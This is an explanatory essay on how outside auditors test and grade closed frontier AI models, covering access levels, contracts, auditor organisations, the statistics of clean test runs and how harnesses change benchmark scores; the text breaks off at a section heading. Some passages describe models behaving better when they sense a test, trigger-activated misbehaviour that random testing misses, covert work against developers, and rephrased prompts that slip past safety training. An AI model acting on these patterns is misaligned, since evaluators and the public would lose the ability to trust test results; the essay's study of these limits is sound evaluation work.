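# How external auditors rate closed frontier AI models: their evidence and their incentives

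## Who grades closed AI models from outside, and on what basis?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model close to the best that exists. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the cutoff at one year behind the state of the art. Many frontier models are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that hold what the model has learned, and outsiders can use the model only through the developer's service. Buyers, insurers, investors and governments want to know what such a model can do and how carefully its developer handles it, but they mostly cannot check for themselves. External auditors try to do this checking. The term loosely covers any organisation outside the developer that tests or grades its models or practices, including many whose work an accountant would not call an audit.

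### What an API call returns

Most of these auditors access the model as a paying customer does, through its API, the interface that programs use to communicate with it. The auditor's program sends a text, the name of a model and a few settings, such as the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. The API returns the answer and some metadata. Some services also return the probabilities the model gave to individual tokens, the word fragments into which models divide text.

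The developer keeps the rest, including the weights and the training data. Many models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers often withhold it or return a summary. The caller also cannot see how the service is put together. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a tester who has only outputs cannot study input and output filters apart from the model. A refusal looks much the same whether it came from the model or a filter. Customers also cannot call some versions of a model, including snapshots from earlier in training, variants with few safeguards, and models that only the developer's staff use.

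### Four kinds of access

Casper and colleagues borrowed the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from software testing and added outside-the-box for contextual information about the model. The questions in the table illustrate what each kind of access allows.

| Access | What the auditor gets | A question that weaker access leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and read outputs, and nothing more | How many of 300 unpublished virology questions does the model answer correctly? |
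| Gray-box | Black-box access plus a partial view of the model's workings, such as its written reasoning or token probabilities | Did the model remark in its reasoning that the task looked like a test? |
| White-box | The weights, the architecture and the activations (the numbers that pass through the model as it works) | Does an ability that the model never shows come back after a little extra training on a copy? |
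| Outside-the-box | Training data, documentation, logs and staff | Did the training data contain the test questions? |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an audit needs at least black-box access, because it gives concrete evidence about the particular system and lets the auditor try new inputs instead of reading records of old ones. It also says the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice, which seems too strong. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is very difficult to ensure that results are very informative outside the test settings. A tester can be sure only that the service gave a particular output to a particular input on the day of the test.

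The argument for giving testers access to a model's weights, known as white-box access, is that it helps them search for failures. Black-box testers can't try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter and can easily miss a failure that only an odd input triggers. Testers with the weights can calculate how each small change to an input would push the model towards a failure, and use that to choose changes instead of guessing. Casper and colleagues list this kind of attack among the main gains of white-box access, along with further training that brings out dormant abilities.

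Outside-the-box access is separate from the other three levels of access. An auditor with every training log would still need the right to query the model to run a test, and having the weights alone would not let an auditor read the training data. Papers also draw the categories differently. Casper and colleagues place fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) under white-box access, while Brundage and colleagues put custom fine-tuning under outside-the-box. Both choices make sense because a developer can let a tester fine-tune a model without handing over its weights. A label such as "white-box" in a published report is therefore a poor substitute for a list of what the tester could do.

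In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators had only black-box access and rarely if ever saw training data or model internals. A few have since gained much more access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six employees of the nonprofit METR now have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. They still have no access to the model architecture, so they do not have full white-box access.

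### Tests, reviews and grades

People use the word "audit" for at least three different products, and much confusion comes from mistaking one for another.

A test result applies to one version of one model. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an early paper from the British government's AI institute (UK AISI), describes the usual methods. Testers ask the model sets of questions, and a second language model grades the answers against an expert's rubric. They also give the model tools and a task, such as finding a "flag" hidden in a target computer. Experts try to get harmful help from it. In the most laborious studies, testers compare people who attempt a task with the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. The automated tests take a few days, and the most intensive work takes several weeks. The institute warned against making strong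 claims from automated tests alone, and thought the science was too young for any outside test to certify a system as safe.

A reviewer of a developer's own evidence starts with a document the developer wrote and need not prompt the model. Anthropic, for example, asked METR to review its pilot report on the risk of sabotage by two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR examined the company's method, test results, deployment information and descriptions of safeguards. Reuters reported that SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is doing a similar review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The reviewer judges whether the developer's argument holds up, and the value of that judgement depends heavily on how much of the underlying material the reviewer saw.

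Some raters grade whole companies on their safety policies, disclosures and emergency plans, working mainly from published documents. These grades are weak evidence about any particular model, because a model can do better or worse in tests than its developer's policies would suggest.

Brundage and colleagues define an assessment as any effort, however informal, to determine the properties of an AI system or its developer. They define an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines records, technologies and claims to give assurance that the claims are accurate or that the company meets a standard. A rating, in ordinary use, is an assessment summarized as a position on a scale. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI auditing as they define it, with deep access to non-public information, did not yet exist at the end of 2025. They nonetheless count METR's sabotage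 review among the first audits at the lowest of their four assurance levels, which are stated degrees of confidence tied to the access and work behind a conclusion. Their paper is the best available overview of the field, but it is partly the field's own account, since its many authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and SaferAI.

### With or without the developer's consent

A solicited assessment has the developer's agreement, usually under a contract that sets the terms of access and publication. An unsolicited rating is made without the developer's request or consent, and is based on public information, public access and any answers the developer volunteers. Model tests can be either, since anyone with an account can run one after release. Reviews of internal evidence are nearly always solicited, because only the developer can provide it. Company grades are mostly unsolicited.

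Solicited testers see more than unsolicited raters do, and they see it earlier, often before the public does. But the developer chooses them, and Brundage and colleagues describe the contracts as confidential, individually negotiated and rarely visible even to regulators. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Unsolicited raters have no contract to lose and can publish when they like, but they rely mostly on what the company decided to publish, so the developer influences their results too.

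### The auditors

The field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification of AI companies. He gave NPR that estimate in September 2026.

Governments run some of the best-equipped testers. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began building its evaluation team in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both have tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, and Brundage and colleagues cite these tests as examples of access beyond the ordinary API. A state body can also draw on national security knowledge that no private tester has, such as how a real attacker would work.

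Among the nonprofits, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies how far models can carry out long tasks on their own and what risks follow, and SecureBio tests knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon. Apollo Research, which Brundage and colleagues counted as a nonprofit in January 2026, looks for models that covertly work against their developers' intentions. Transluce studies model behaviour and how to evaluate it. In late 2026, several of them became embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer for a period with access to some internal systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that analyses models' internals. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The blogger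 thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, puts Apollo's team at six people for four months.

Commercial testers sell evaluations. Irregular concentrates on security and hacking, and Vals AI scores models on specialised professional tasks. Vals grew from 8 to about 30 employees during 2025 and raised $40 million from investors in August, according to Newmoney's *Η ασφάλεια της AI απέναντι στα συμφέροντα μιας αγοράς τρισ*, a Greek business report of October 2026. Large consultancies have also entered the field. Accenture is working with Anthropic as an evaluator, and it already had an agreement with a different part of the company to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses, as NPR noted.

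Benchmark organisations maintain fixed sets of tasks and publish comparable scores. Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, and the ARC Prize Foundation runs the ARC-AGI series of reasoning puzzles. These benchmarks mainly measure ability, so a high score may suggest that a model is more useful to customers and also that it could do more harm if misused.

Other groups rate the companies themselves. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, publishes the AI Safety Index, which gives AI companies letter grades. The nonprofit SaferAI rates how companies manage risk. Researchers at Stanford started the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much a company discloses, not how safe its models are. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues found that graders of companies' safety frameworks had disclosed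 only limited use of non-public information.

### One model, from release to grade

Suppose a developer's engineers use a finished model, called Heron, for two months before any outsider hears of it. Heron's behavior during that time is evidence, but outsiders get it only if the developer shares it.

Outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice, Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI capabilities, told NPR. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of outside evaluations, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. SecureBio agreed on five business days with OpenAI's Astra model, but received four and cut back the scope of its work.

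Heron's testers receive an API key to a nearly final version of the model. If its safeguards are active and it doesn't answer a question about a pathogen, the testers can't tell whether it lacks the information or the safeguards blocked the answer. They therefore ask for a version without safeguards, which the developer may or may not supply. If the developer updates Heron halfway through the week of testing, the results from before the update apply only to the previous version.

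Results also depend on which tasks and tools the testers choose and how many attempts they allow. The effort to bring out what a model can do is called elicitation, and too little of it makes a model look weaker than it is. UK AISI admitted that it was far from being able to claim that it reached the limit of a model's abilities. Heron may also detect signs that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would, a problem that evaluators call evaluation awareness.

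Suppose Heron scores 62% on a set of questions about laboratory work. Nobody can tell from that score whether Heron is dangerous or safe without deciding what score would be alarming and why. UK AISI wants to set such thresholds in advance. Brundage and colleagues report that the criteria for passing or failing often stay implicit, which makes it possible to choose them after seeing the result.

The draft then goes to the developer, which may have the right to correct it, redact it or, under some contracts, block it. Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions information that malicious actors could use and commercially sensitive details of computing power and training. But readers can still lose important evidence. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR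 could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had secured a clause allowing it to disclose this, which Heron's testers lack, and it printed a table of what it could and could not discuss.

Heron goes on sale with a system card, the report in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards. The card describes the outside testing in two sentences and does not name the testers. Brundage and colleagues have found the same omission in real system cards. Benchmark organisations and academics buy API access and publish scores for whichever version is available that week.

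Some months later, an analyst at a company rater opens the card. She has to score those two sentences under a heading such as "external testing" and decide whether silence about a risk means that the company did no work on it or published none. She then weighs all this against the company's policies on security and whistleblowing, and gives the company a C+. The shortened test and the missing variant could have affected that grade only if the testers published their own account and the analyst looked for it.

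## What can testing through an API prove?

If a model gives a tester working instructions for something dangerous through an API, that proves the model can do it, however many safe answers it gives afterwards. Testing can't prove that the model never does it, because the tester can try only a few of the possible inputs. Casper and colleagues point out that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black-box system unless the tester adds assumptions. A test that finds no failures does still limit how common they can be under the conditions of the test.

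The failure has to be real. A grading model can mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one, and instructions that look expert may not work. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) weighs a finding by how often the test procedure raises a false alarm. If it does so one time in 100, a reproduced finding is up to 100 times more likely from a model that has the ability than from one that lacks it. Even then, the finding shows only that the failure is possible, not how often users will see it.

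### The limit that a clean run sets

Suppose every request has the same chance p of failing, and the requests are independent of each other. One request goes well with probability 1 − p, and n requests all go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The tester wants to know how large p could be before a clean run would be surprising. By convention, "surprising" means a probability of 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

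Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When n is large, p is small and ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Clean trials | Exact upper limit (95%) | 3/n | Failures this allows in 100 million similar requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 2.95 million |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% | 574,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% | 299,000 |
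| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.03% | 30,000 |

A tester who sends 1,000 requests and sees no failure can rule out a failure rate much above 0.3%. At that rate, a popular service that handles 100 million requests would still produce 300,000 failures.

The 95% means that if the rate were 0.3% or higher, at most about one such test in twenty would come back clean. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.3%. The 0.3% is also an upper limit on the rate, not an estimate of it. Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that nobody saw in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more frequent than it is.

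A test run with no failures is strong evidence against a high failure rate but weak evidence against a low one. Kaur, who works at the research lab of the security company APIsec, calculated this for AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. A model that fails once in 100 requests would pass all 520 only 0.5% of the time, but one that fails once in 1,000 would pass 59% of the time. Reducing that 59% chance to below 5% takes 2,995 prompts, and the same test for a failure rate of one in 100,000 takes almost 300,000. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks can support claims about common harms but fall far short of supporting claims about rare, catastrophic ones. The failure rates are assumptions, since nobody has good measurements of them, but the conclusion holds for most plausible rates.

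Kaur also claims that a clean run can be stronger evidence than a single failure. The calculation compares two hypotheses, failure rates of 1% and 0.5%. A clean run on 520 prompts is about 14 times likelier under the lower rate. One failure in 520 is also likelier under the lower rate, by a factor of about 7, because a 1% rate should have produced around five failures. Both results favor the lower rate, so the comparison doesn't show good news outweighing bad. Someone who wants to know whether the model can fail in this way at all should still care more about the one failure.

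### When the limit doesn't carry over to real use

The limit in the table applies only to "similar" requests, meaning requests that come from the same source as the test's requests, in the same proportions. If a model fails on a kind of request that the test rarely includes but customers often send, 1,000 trials without a failure put no limit on the failure rate that customers see.

Some evidence suggests that the gap is wide. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, another public set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. On one measure of similarity, the test prompts scored 0.18 against each other and 0.057 against the real messages. But the real messages came from ordinary use, and the test prompts are meant to look like attacks. A fair comparison would need a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

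In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) analyzes models that behave badly only when the input contains a trigger, a feature that is rare in tests but common in use. One example is a self-driving car that engineers test mostly on dry roads but sell to someone who lives with snow. Suppose the trigger occurs in one test prompt out of 10,000 but in a tenth of real requests. A tester who sends 1,000 random prompts will miss it about 90% of the time, and will then see the same answers a safe model would give. A 95% chance of hitting the trigger at least once takes about 30,000 prompts. Choosing each prompt based on earlier answers doesn't help if the trigger's location is effectively random.

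These worst-case proofs cover models that behave identically to a safe one except on the trigger, and they don't show how many real models are like that. They also slightly overstate the benefit of seeing inside the model. Srivastava's white-box evaluator is allowed to draw samples from real use and the black-box evaluator isn't, so part of the white-box advantage comes from better data.

The calculation also fails for deliberate attackers, because they don't send random requests. When one attempt fails, they change it and try again, and once something works, they can reuse it and tell others. If one prompt in a million gets past the safeguards, a random test will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker needs to find it only once. That may not take much searching. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that simple rephrasing has been enough to get harmful requests past a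 model's safety training.

Testers respond by attacking the model themselves. An expert who sends 100 messages, each shaped by the last reply, has run one trial, not 100. Kaur's rule is to count whole campaigns, each starting afresh with no shared information. The weight of an unsuccessful campaign then depends on how often the same procedure succeeds against a model known to be dangerous and how often it succeeds against an acceptable one. If those rates are 90% and 10%, a single failed campaign shifts the odds ninefold towards safety, as much as about 4,400 random prompts would when the worrying rate is one in 1,000. If they are 90% and 85%, the factor is only 1.5. Kaur invented these percentages to show the arithmetic. Real ones are hard to find. Laboratories often build reference models with a known dangerous ability but almost never report how often their tests catch them.

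Extrapolation can partly make up for the shortage of trials. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) takes each test query's probability of producing a bad output and uses the highest of these probabilities to project how the risk grows over far more queries. The method relies on the test queries resembling future ones, and the paper suggests building them from past usage or a small trial release. Someone testing through the public API lacks the developer's records of past usage.

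### Comparing two scores

Many published tests report a score and a ranking instead of a count of failures. If one model gets 160 of 200 questions right and another gets 168, their scores are 80% and 84%, and a leaderboard would rank the second model higher.

The standard error measures how much a score would typically change if the tester drew a fresh set of questions of the same kind. For answers marked right or wrong, it is √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. That gives 2.8 percentage points for the first model and 2.6 for the second. If each model answered its own 200 questions, the standard error of the difference is √(2.8² + 2.6²), or 3.8 points, so the gap of 4 points is about one standard error. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from −3.5 to +11.5 points, so it's quite possible that the first model is better. Each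 model would need to answer about 700 questions for the 95% interval around a 4-point gap at these scores to exclude zero.

Evaluators often left this arithmetic out. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set it out for language models and recommended an easy improvement, paired comparison. If both models answered the same 200 questions, the tester can compare them question by question. Questions that both got right or both got wrong cancel out, leaving only those that one model got right and the other got wrong.

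If the same two scores came from a test where the second model was right and the first wrong on 10 questions, and the reverse happened on 2, the standard error of the difference falls to 1.7 points. The 4-point gap is then 2.3 standard errors, which is fairly good evidence of a difference. If the split was 30 and 22 instead, the scores would still be 80% and 84%, but the standard error would be 3.6 points and there would be hardly any evidence of a difference. A reader who has only the two percentages can't tell these cases apart, which is a good reason for testers to publish results question by question.

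Both calculations assume that the questions are independent, but often they aren't. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several questions about it wrong. When Miller recalculated the standard error with passages as the units, it rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The 9,622 questions gave the same precision as about 1,000 independent ones.

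The same thing weakens a clean safety test. Imagine that a tester writes 40 harmful requests and makes 25 variants of each. Even with a modest correlation of 0.1 between variants, those 1,000 prompts carry about as much information as 294 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to roughly 1%. (Kaur warns that this correction is only approximate.)

Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, for example, reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. But the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card didn't give the number of bad responses. Kaur points out that users receive individual responses, so the rate that matters to them is the share of responses that are bad, which can't be calculated from the card.

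A model can answer the same question differently on different tries, so asking each question several times and averaging the results removes some of the noise. In one of Miller's worked examples, asking each question twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from which questions happen to be in the test. If the test needs only a short answer with no written reasoning, and the API returns token probabilities, auditors can sometimes use those instead of repeats. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier answers, since this changes the behaviour under test and can even increase the uncertainty.

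Another problem with leaderboards is that they compare many models at once. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) tested six open models on 1,497 shared questions. Six models make 15 pairs, and each extra pair is another chance to mistake luck for a real difference. The paper recommends trusting a ranking only after accounting for the number of comparisons and for the fact that the models answered the same questions. Ordinary practice seems to fall well short of this. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a 2026 study by Messing found that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. Even a correct standard error covers only random variation from sampling, not, for example, the effect of the harness, the software that runs the test.

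### Refusals and helpful-only models

All these calculations assume that the answers come from the model alone. But a public API gives access to a system that also includes filters, usage limits and servers that sometimes fail.

Suppose Heron refuses 120 of 300 virology questions and answers 150 of the other 180 correctly. If the tester counts refusals as wrong answers, Heron scores 50%. If she leaves them out, it scores 83%. If Heron could have correctly answered every question it refused, its real score would be 90%. All three scores are valid. The 50% describes what an ordinary customer gets, and the 90% is the worst case if someone finds a way around the refusals. With only the public API, the tester can't tell where Heron's real score falls between 50% and 90%.

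An apparent refusal may be an API failure, and an auditor who mistakes one for the other will credit the model with a safeguard it didn't show. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes 400 runs in which four models tried to break into a deliberately vulnerable computer system. An early draft reported that Claude Sonnet had refused 42% of the time. A later check showed that all 91 supposed refusals were capacity failures at Anthropic's API, and the corrected number of refusals across all four models was zero.

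To estimate the worst that a model could do, testers need a version that follows instructions and hasn't been trained to refuse harmful ones, usually called a "helpful-only" model. UK AISI asks developers for this version as well as the one they plan to release, and for the ability to switch the surrounding safeguards on and off. With both versions, testers can measure what the model is able to do separately from how much of that the safeguards hold back, which they can't do through the public API. A helpful-only score is still not an upper limit, because better prompts or tools might raise it.

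Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that limits on how many requests a customer may send can leave a tester with too few trials for a statistically meaningful result. Seeing the model's written reasoning can help a tester distinguish a refusal, or an apparent lack of effort, from a real lack of ability. They also explain that developers hesitate to expand access because a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack, and a leak of what testers learned about the safeguards would help other attackers. Charnock and colleagues think contracts, restricted accounts and similar precautions can probably manage these risks.

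A tester can query a helpful-only model through an API without seeing its weights, so Charnock and colleagues class this as black-box access. Being limited to an API therefore restricts a tester with a special arrangement much less than one who signs up as a customer.

### The case for going beyond black-box access

The debate about access began before the 2024 paper by Casper and colleagues, but later work draws heavily on their argument. When the paper appeared, governments were starting to call for audits of AI systems, often without saying what auditors should be able to see, and the publicly known outside audits of leading models had been black-box. Casper and colleagues worried that black-box audits would become the norm, and they mention that companies had lobbied for this. In 2021, Google told the European Union that testing inputs and outputs would always be a better way to check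 an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, a claim the paper calls unsubstantiated.

Their central argument, which the trigger example illustrates, is that black-box testers have to guess which inputs matter. This is the strongest part of the case, and the later mathematical work mostly quantifies it.

They also argue that black-box results can mislead even about the inputs testers try. A system may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still reason in a biased way. A developer who knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the flaw. Testers can partly guard against this by keeping their questions private, but each question they send to an ordinary API passes through the developer's servers.

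Black-box methods are also poor at explaining why a model did something. Testers can change the input and watch the output, but this often fails to identify the cause, and a language model's own account of its reasons tends not to match how it reached the answer. When developers don't know the cause, their main remedy is to train the model on the examples that failed, which may not fix the underlying problem. This matters a great deal to a developer who has to fix the model or a person with a legal right to an explanation, but less to a rater who only needs to know how often the model fails.

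The paper also describes what testers could do with the weights. They could run guided searches for failures, train the model further, and disturb its internal activations directly. Disturbing the activations may expose problems that are hard to reach through text.

The paper concedes that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones, including guided searches, and that handwritten prompts are among the most effective. But it argues that the two approaches find different attacks. White-box searches can find apparently nonsensical strings that cause failures and that no human tester would think to try. The paper also notes that some successful attacks on closed models began as white-box attacks on open models, which researchers then applied to the closed ones.

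The paper's most ambitious claim is that looking inside a model can give evidence that a failure is absent. Its example is a model that might pander to a user's politics. A black-box tester can only collect conversations in which the model doesn't pander. A white-box tester could check whether the model's internal activations reveal if the user is liberal or conservative. If no classifier can tell from the activations, the model lacks the information it would need to pander. The argument is good in principle, but in practice the tester will have tried only some classifiers, and their failure doesn't prove that the information is absent. The paper acknowledges that these methods are imperfect and that thorough analysis of large models is an unsolved problem.

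Outside-the-box information is probably the most immediately useful. A tester who has read the developer's internal results can use a short testing period to look for what the developer missed. A tester with access to the training data can find copyrighted or abusive material, or signs of tampering.

The paper reviews techniques and makes a convincing case that more access permits more kinds of test. It doesn't report an experiment in which two teams audited the same model with different access, so it doesn't show how much more those tests would find in a week. Charnock and colleagues cite later evidence on this from Che and others, who found in 2025 that testers could attack a model more effectively with access to its internal state than with queries alone.

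Work since then has mostly made the argument more specific. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) sorted techniques by the access each one needs. Attacking a model's safeguards with chosen prompts, or testing it on unfamiliar kinds of data, needs only black-box access. Looking for a hidden trigger by measuring how sensitive the outputs are to small changes needs deeper access. They also describe black-box evaluation as mostly a matter of asking a machine whether it is safe. That is unfair to tests of ability, such as having a model find a hidden flag on a target computer, because the result doesn't depend on what the model claims about itself.

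Charnock and colleagues treated access to the model, information about it, and testing time as separate factors, because a tester with the weights and three days may learn less than one with an API and a month. They would accept black-box access with minimal information for a minor update or a low-risk model, and reserve white-box access for cases such as a large jump in ability or a release decision that depends on the result. Their approach seems more useful than asking whether black-box access is sufficient in general.

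### What black-box tests do well

One good argument for black-box testing is that it costs less. UK AISI describes automated tests as scalable and efficient enough to cover a large proportion of the abilities that concern it, and uses them to decide where slower work by experts is worthwhile. A tester who needs only an API doesn't have to arrange a secure room or a way to examine the weights without being able to copy them. Charnock and colleagues also count the low risk of leaks as an advantage of black-box access.

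API access also lets anyone with an account rerun a published test after the model's release, including people the developer would never have invited. Agreement between several groups who chose their own questions is stronger evidence than one group's result. Rerunning a test is a fair check only if the service still runs the same model, which outsiders can't always confirm.

The API is also close to what customers use. If a hospital wants to know how often a service gives wrong answers about drug doses, it should test the service, filters included, on questions like the ones its staff will ask. Results from a helpful-only model or a study of the weights would be the wrong evidence for that purpose. Such errors are also likely to be common enough to measure well with a few thousand trials.

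Black-box tests are also good at refuting claims. If a developer states that its model never gives a certain kind of help, one reproducible counterexample disproves it, and finding one requires no contract with the developer. Confirming such a statement is much harder. Brundage and colleagues call assessments from public information and public products "valuable but insufficient", partly because readers often can't learn the exact test conditions or whether someone softened or withheld a bad result. Testers can largely fix that for their own work by publishing every prompt, setting and answer, but not for tests the developer ran before release on versions of the model that the public API never offered.

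## Why do testers report different scores for the same model?

Testers make choices that affect a model's score. Before the test, they pick a harness, decide which tools to allow, limit how long the model may reason and how many attempts it gets, and define what counts as a success. Afterwards, they decide which runs to include. Two careful testers can therefore publish very different scores and both be right about what they measured. Standard errors don't account for differences in these choices.

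The effect of extra attempts is the easiest to calculate. The programmer Simon Willison noted that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.2% "within four attempts" on a test of reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from its compiled code. If attempts are independent, Astra's success rate on a single attempt could be as low as 70%, because a model that succeeds 70% of the time fails four times in a row with probability 0.3^4, or 0.8%. The 99.2% is the relevant figure for an attacker who can try four times and see which attempt worked, but someone who needs the first answer to be right needs the single-attempt rate.

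### Astra at 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do and what the goal is, and the score compares the number of actions the model took with the number human testers took. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) reports two headline scores for the same model because ARC Prize ran it in two harnesses.

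The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface. Between turns, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
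|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The 62.7% score shows how Astra compares with other models when all of them play through the same plain interface. The 99.9% score shows how well Astra plays with the memory features that OpenAI built for it. Each score is the best of six results, and the two came from different effort settings. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the plain interface and 98.6% with the memory features.

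Reasoning effort affects scores a great deal in the first harness and hardly at all in the second. Oddly, low effort scored worse than none in the Standard harness. This could be noise, but it's hard to tell because ARC Prize bases each score on a single run. Its testing policy also caps spending at $10,000 per run, and all twelve Astra runs cost more than that. A tester who stopped each run at the cap could well have got different scores.

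Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the two scores came from different harnesses, as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, admitting that TNW had made the same comparison. Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, still a huge improvement.

ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a maze solver, then programs to handle combat and moving patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, and warns against comparing them with the results of its human testers, who could not run code.

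### The dispute over fair elicitation

ARC Prize's two harnesses followed a dispute with OpenAI that summer. OpenAI investigated Sol's poor score and published its findings in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages when the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product, and argues that testing without them reveals little about real use.

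This is a good argument, because a shared interface is biased against a developer that has trained its models to rely on something the interface leaves out. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, part of the dispute was whether ARC Prize had called Sol through an older kind of API that lacked features Claude's API already had. If it did, the standard test put Sol at a disadvantage.

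ARC Prize worries that a tailored harness measures the skill of the developer's engineers, when the benchmark is meant to test the model's own intelligence. In its example, which The Decoder reported when the benchmark came out, Claude Opus 4.6 used a handmade harness and scored 97.1% on a game the harness's makers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. This is strong evidence against harnesses made for particular games, but much weaker evidence against OpenAI's two settings, which had nothing to do with the games.

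François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, drew a similar line. He ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark and accepted general settings that any API customer can use. He conceded that using different settings for different developers creates "a potential parity issue", but found this acceptable as long as testers report the settings and the cost. This seems reasonable to me, but the line is less clear than it looks, since a developer can choose which general features to build with a famous benchmark in mind. Developers also know the best settings for their own models and have no reason to find them for anyone else's. OpenAI's 38.3% for Sol was higher than the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored, but Opus 5 had played different games in a different harness.

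The right setup depends on what the reader wants to know.

| Setup | Good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One plain harness for all models | Comparing models, and following progress over time | Understates models that need a feature it lacks |
| The developer's general settings | Predicting what customers of that product will get | Comparisons between developers become less fair |
| A harness built for the task, with tools | Estimating the most that someone could get out of the model | Part of the score belongs to whoever built the harness |
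| A fixed budget of money or tokens | Comparing value for money | May stop a model that would have succeeded later |

Someone testing for dangerous abilities should usually use the strongest setup available, including the developer's own, because underestimating the model is the more serious mistake and a skilled attacker would also build a good harness. The plain harness is better for ranking models, but readers of the ranking should remember that it can understate some models' abilities.

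### GPT-5.6 Sol at 11 hours, 71 hours or over 270

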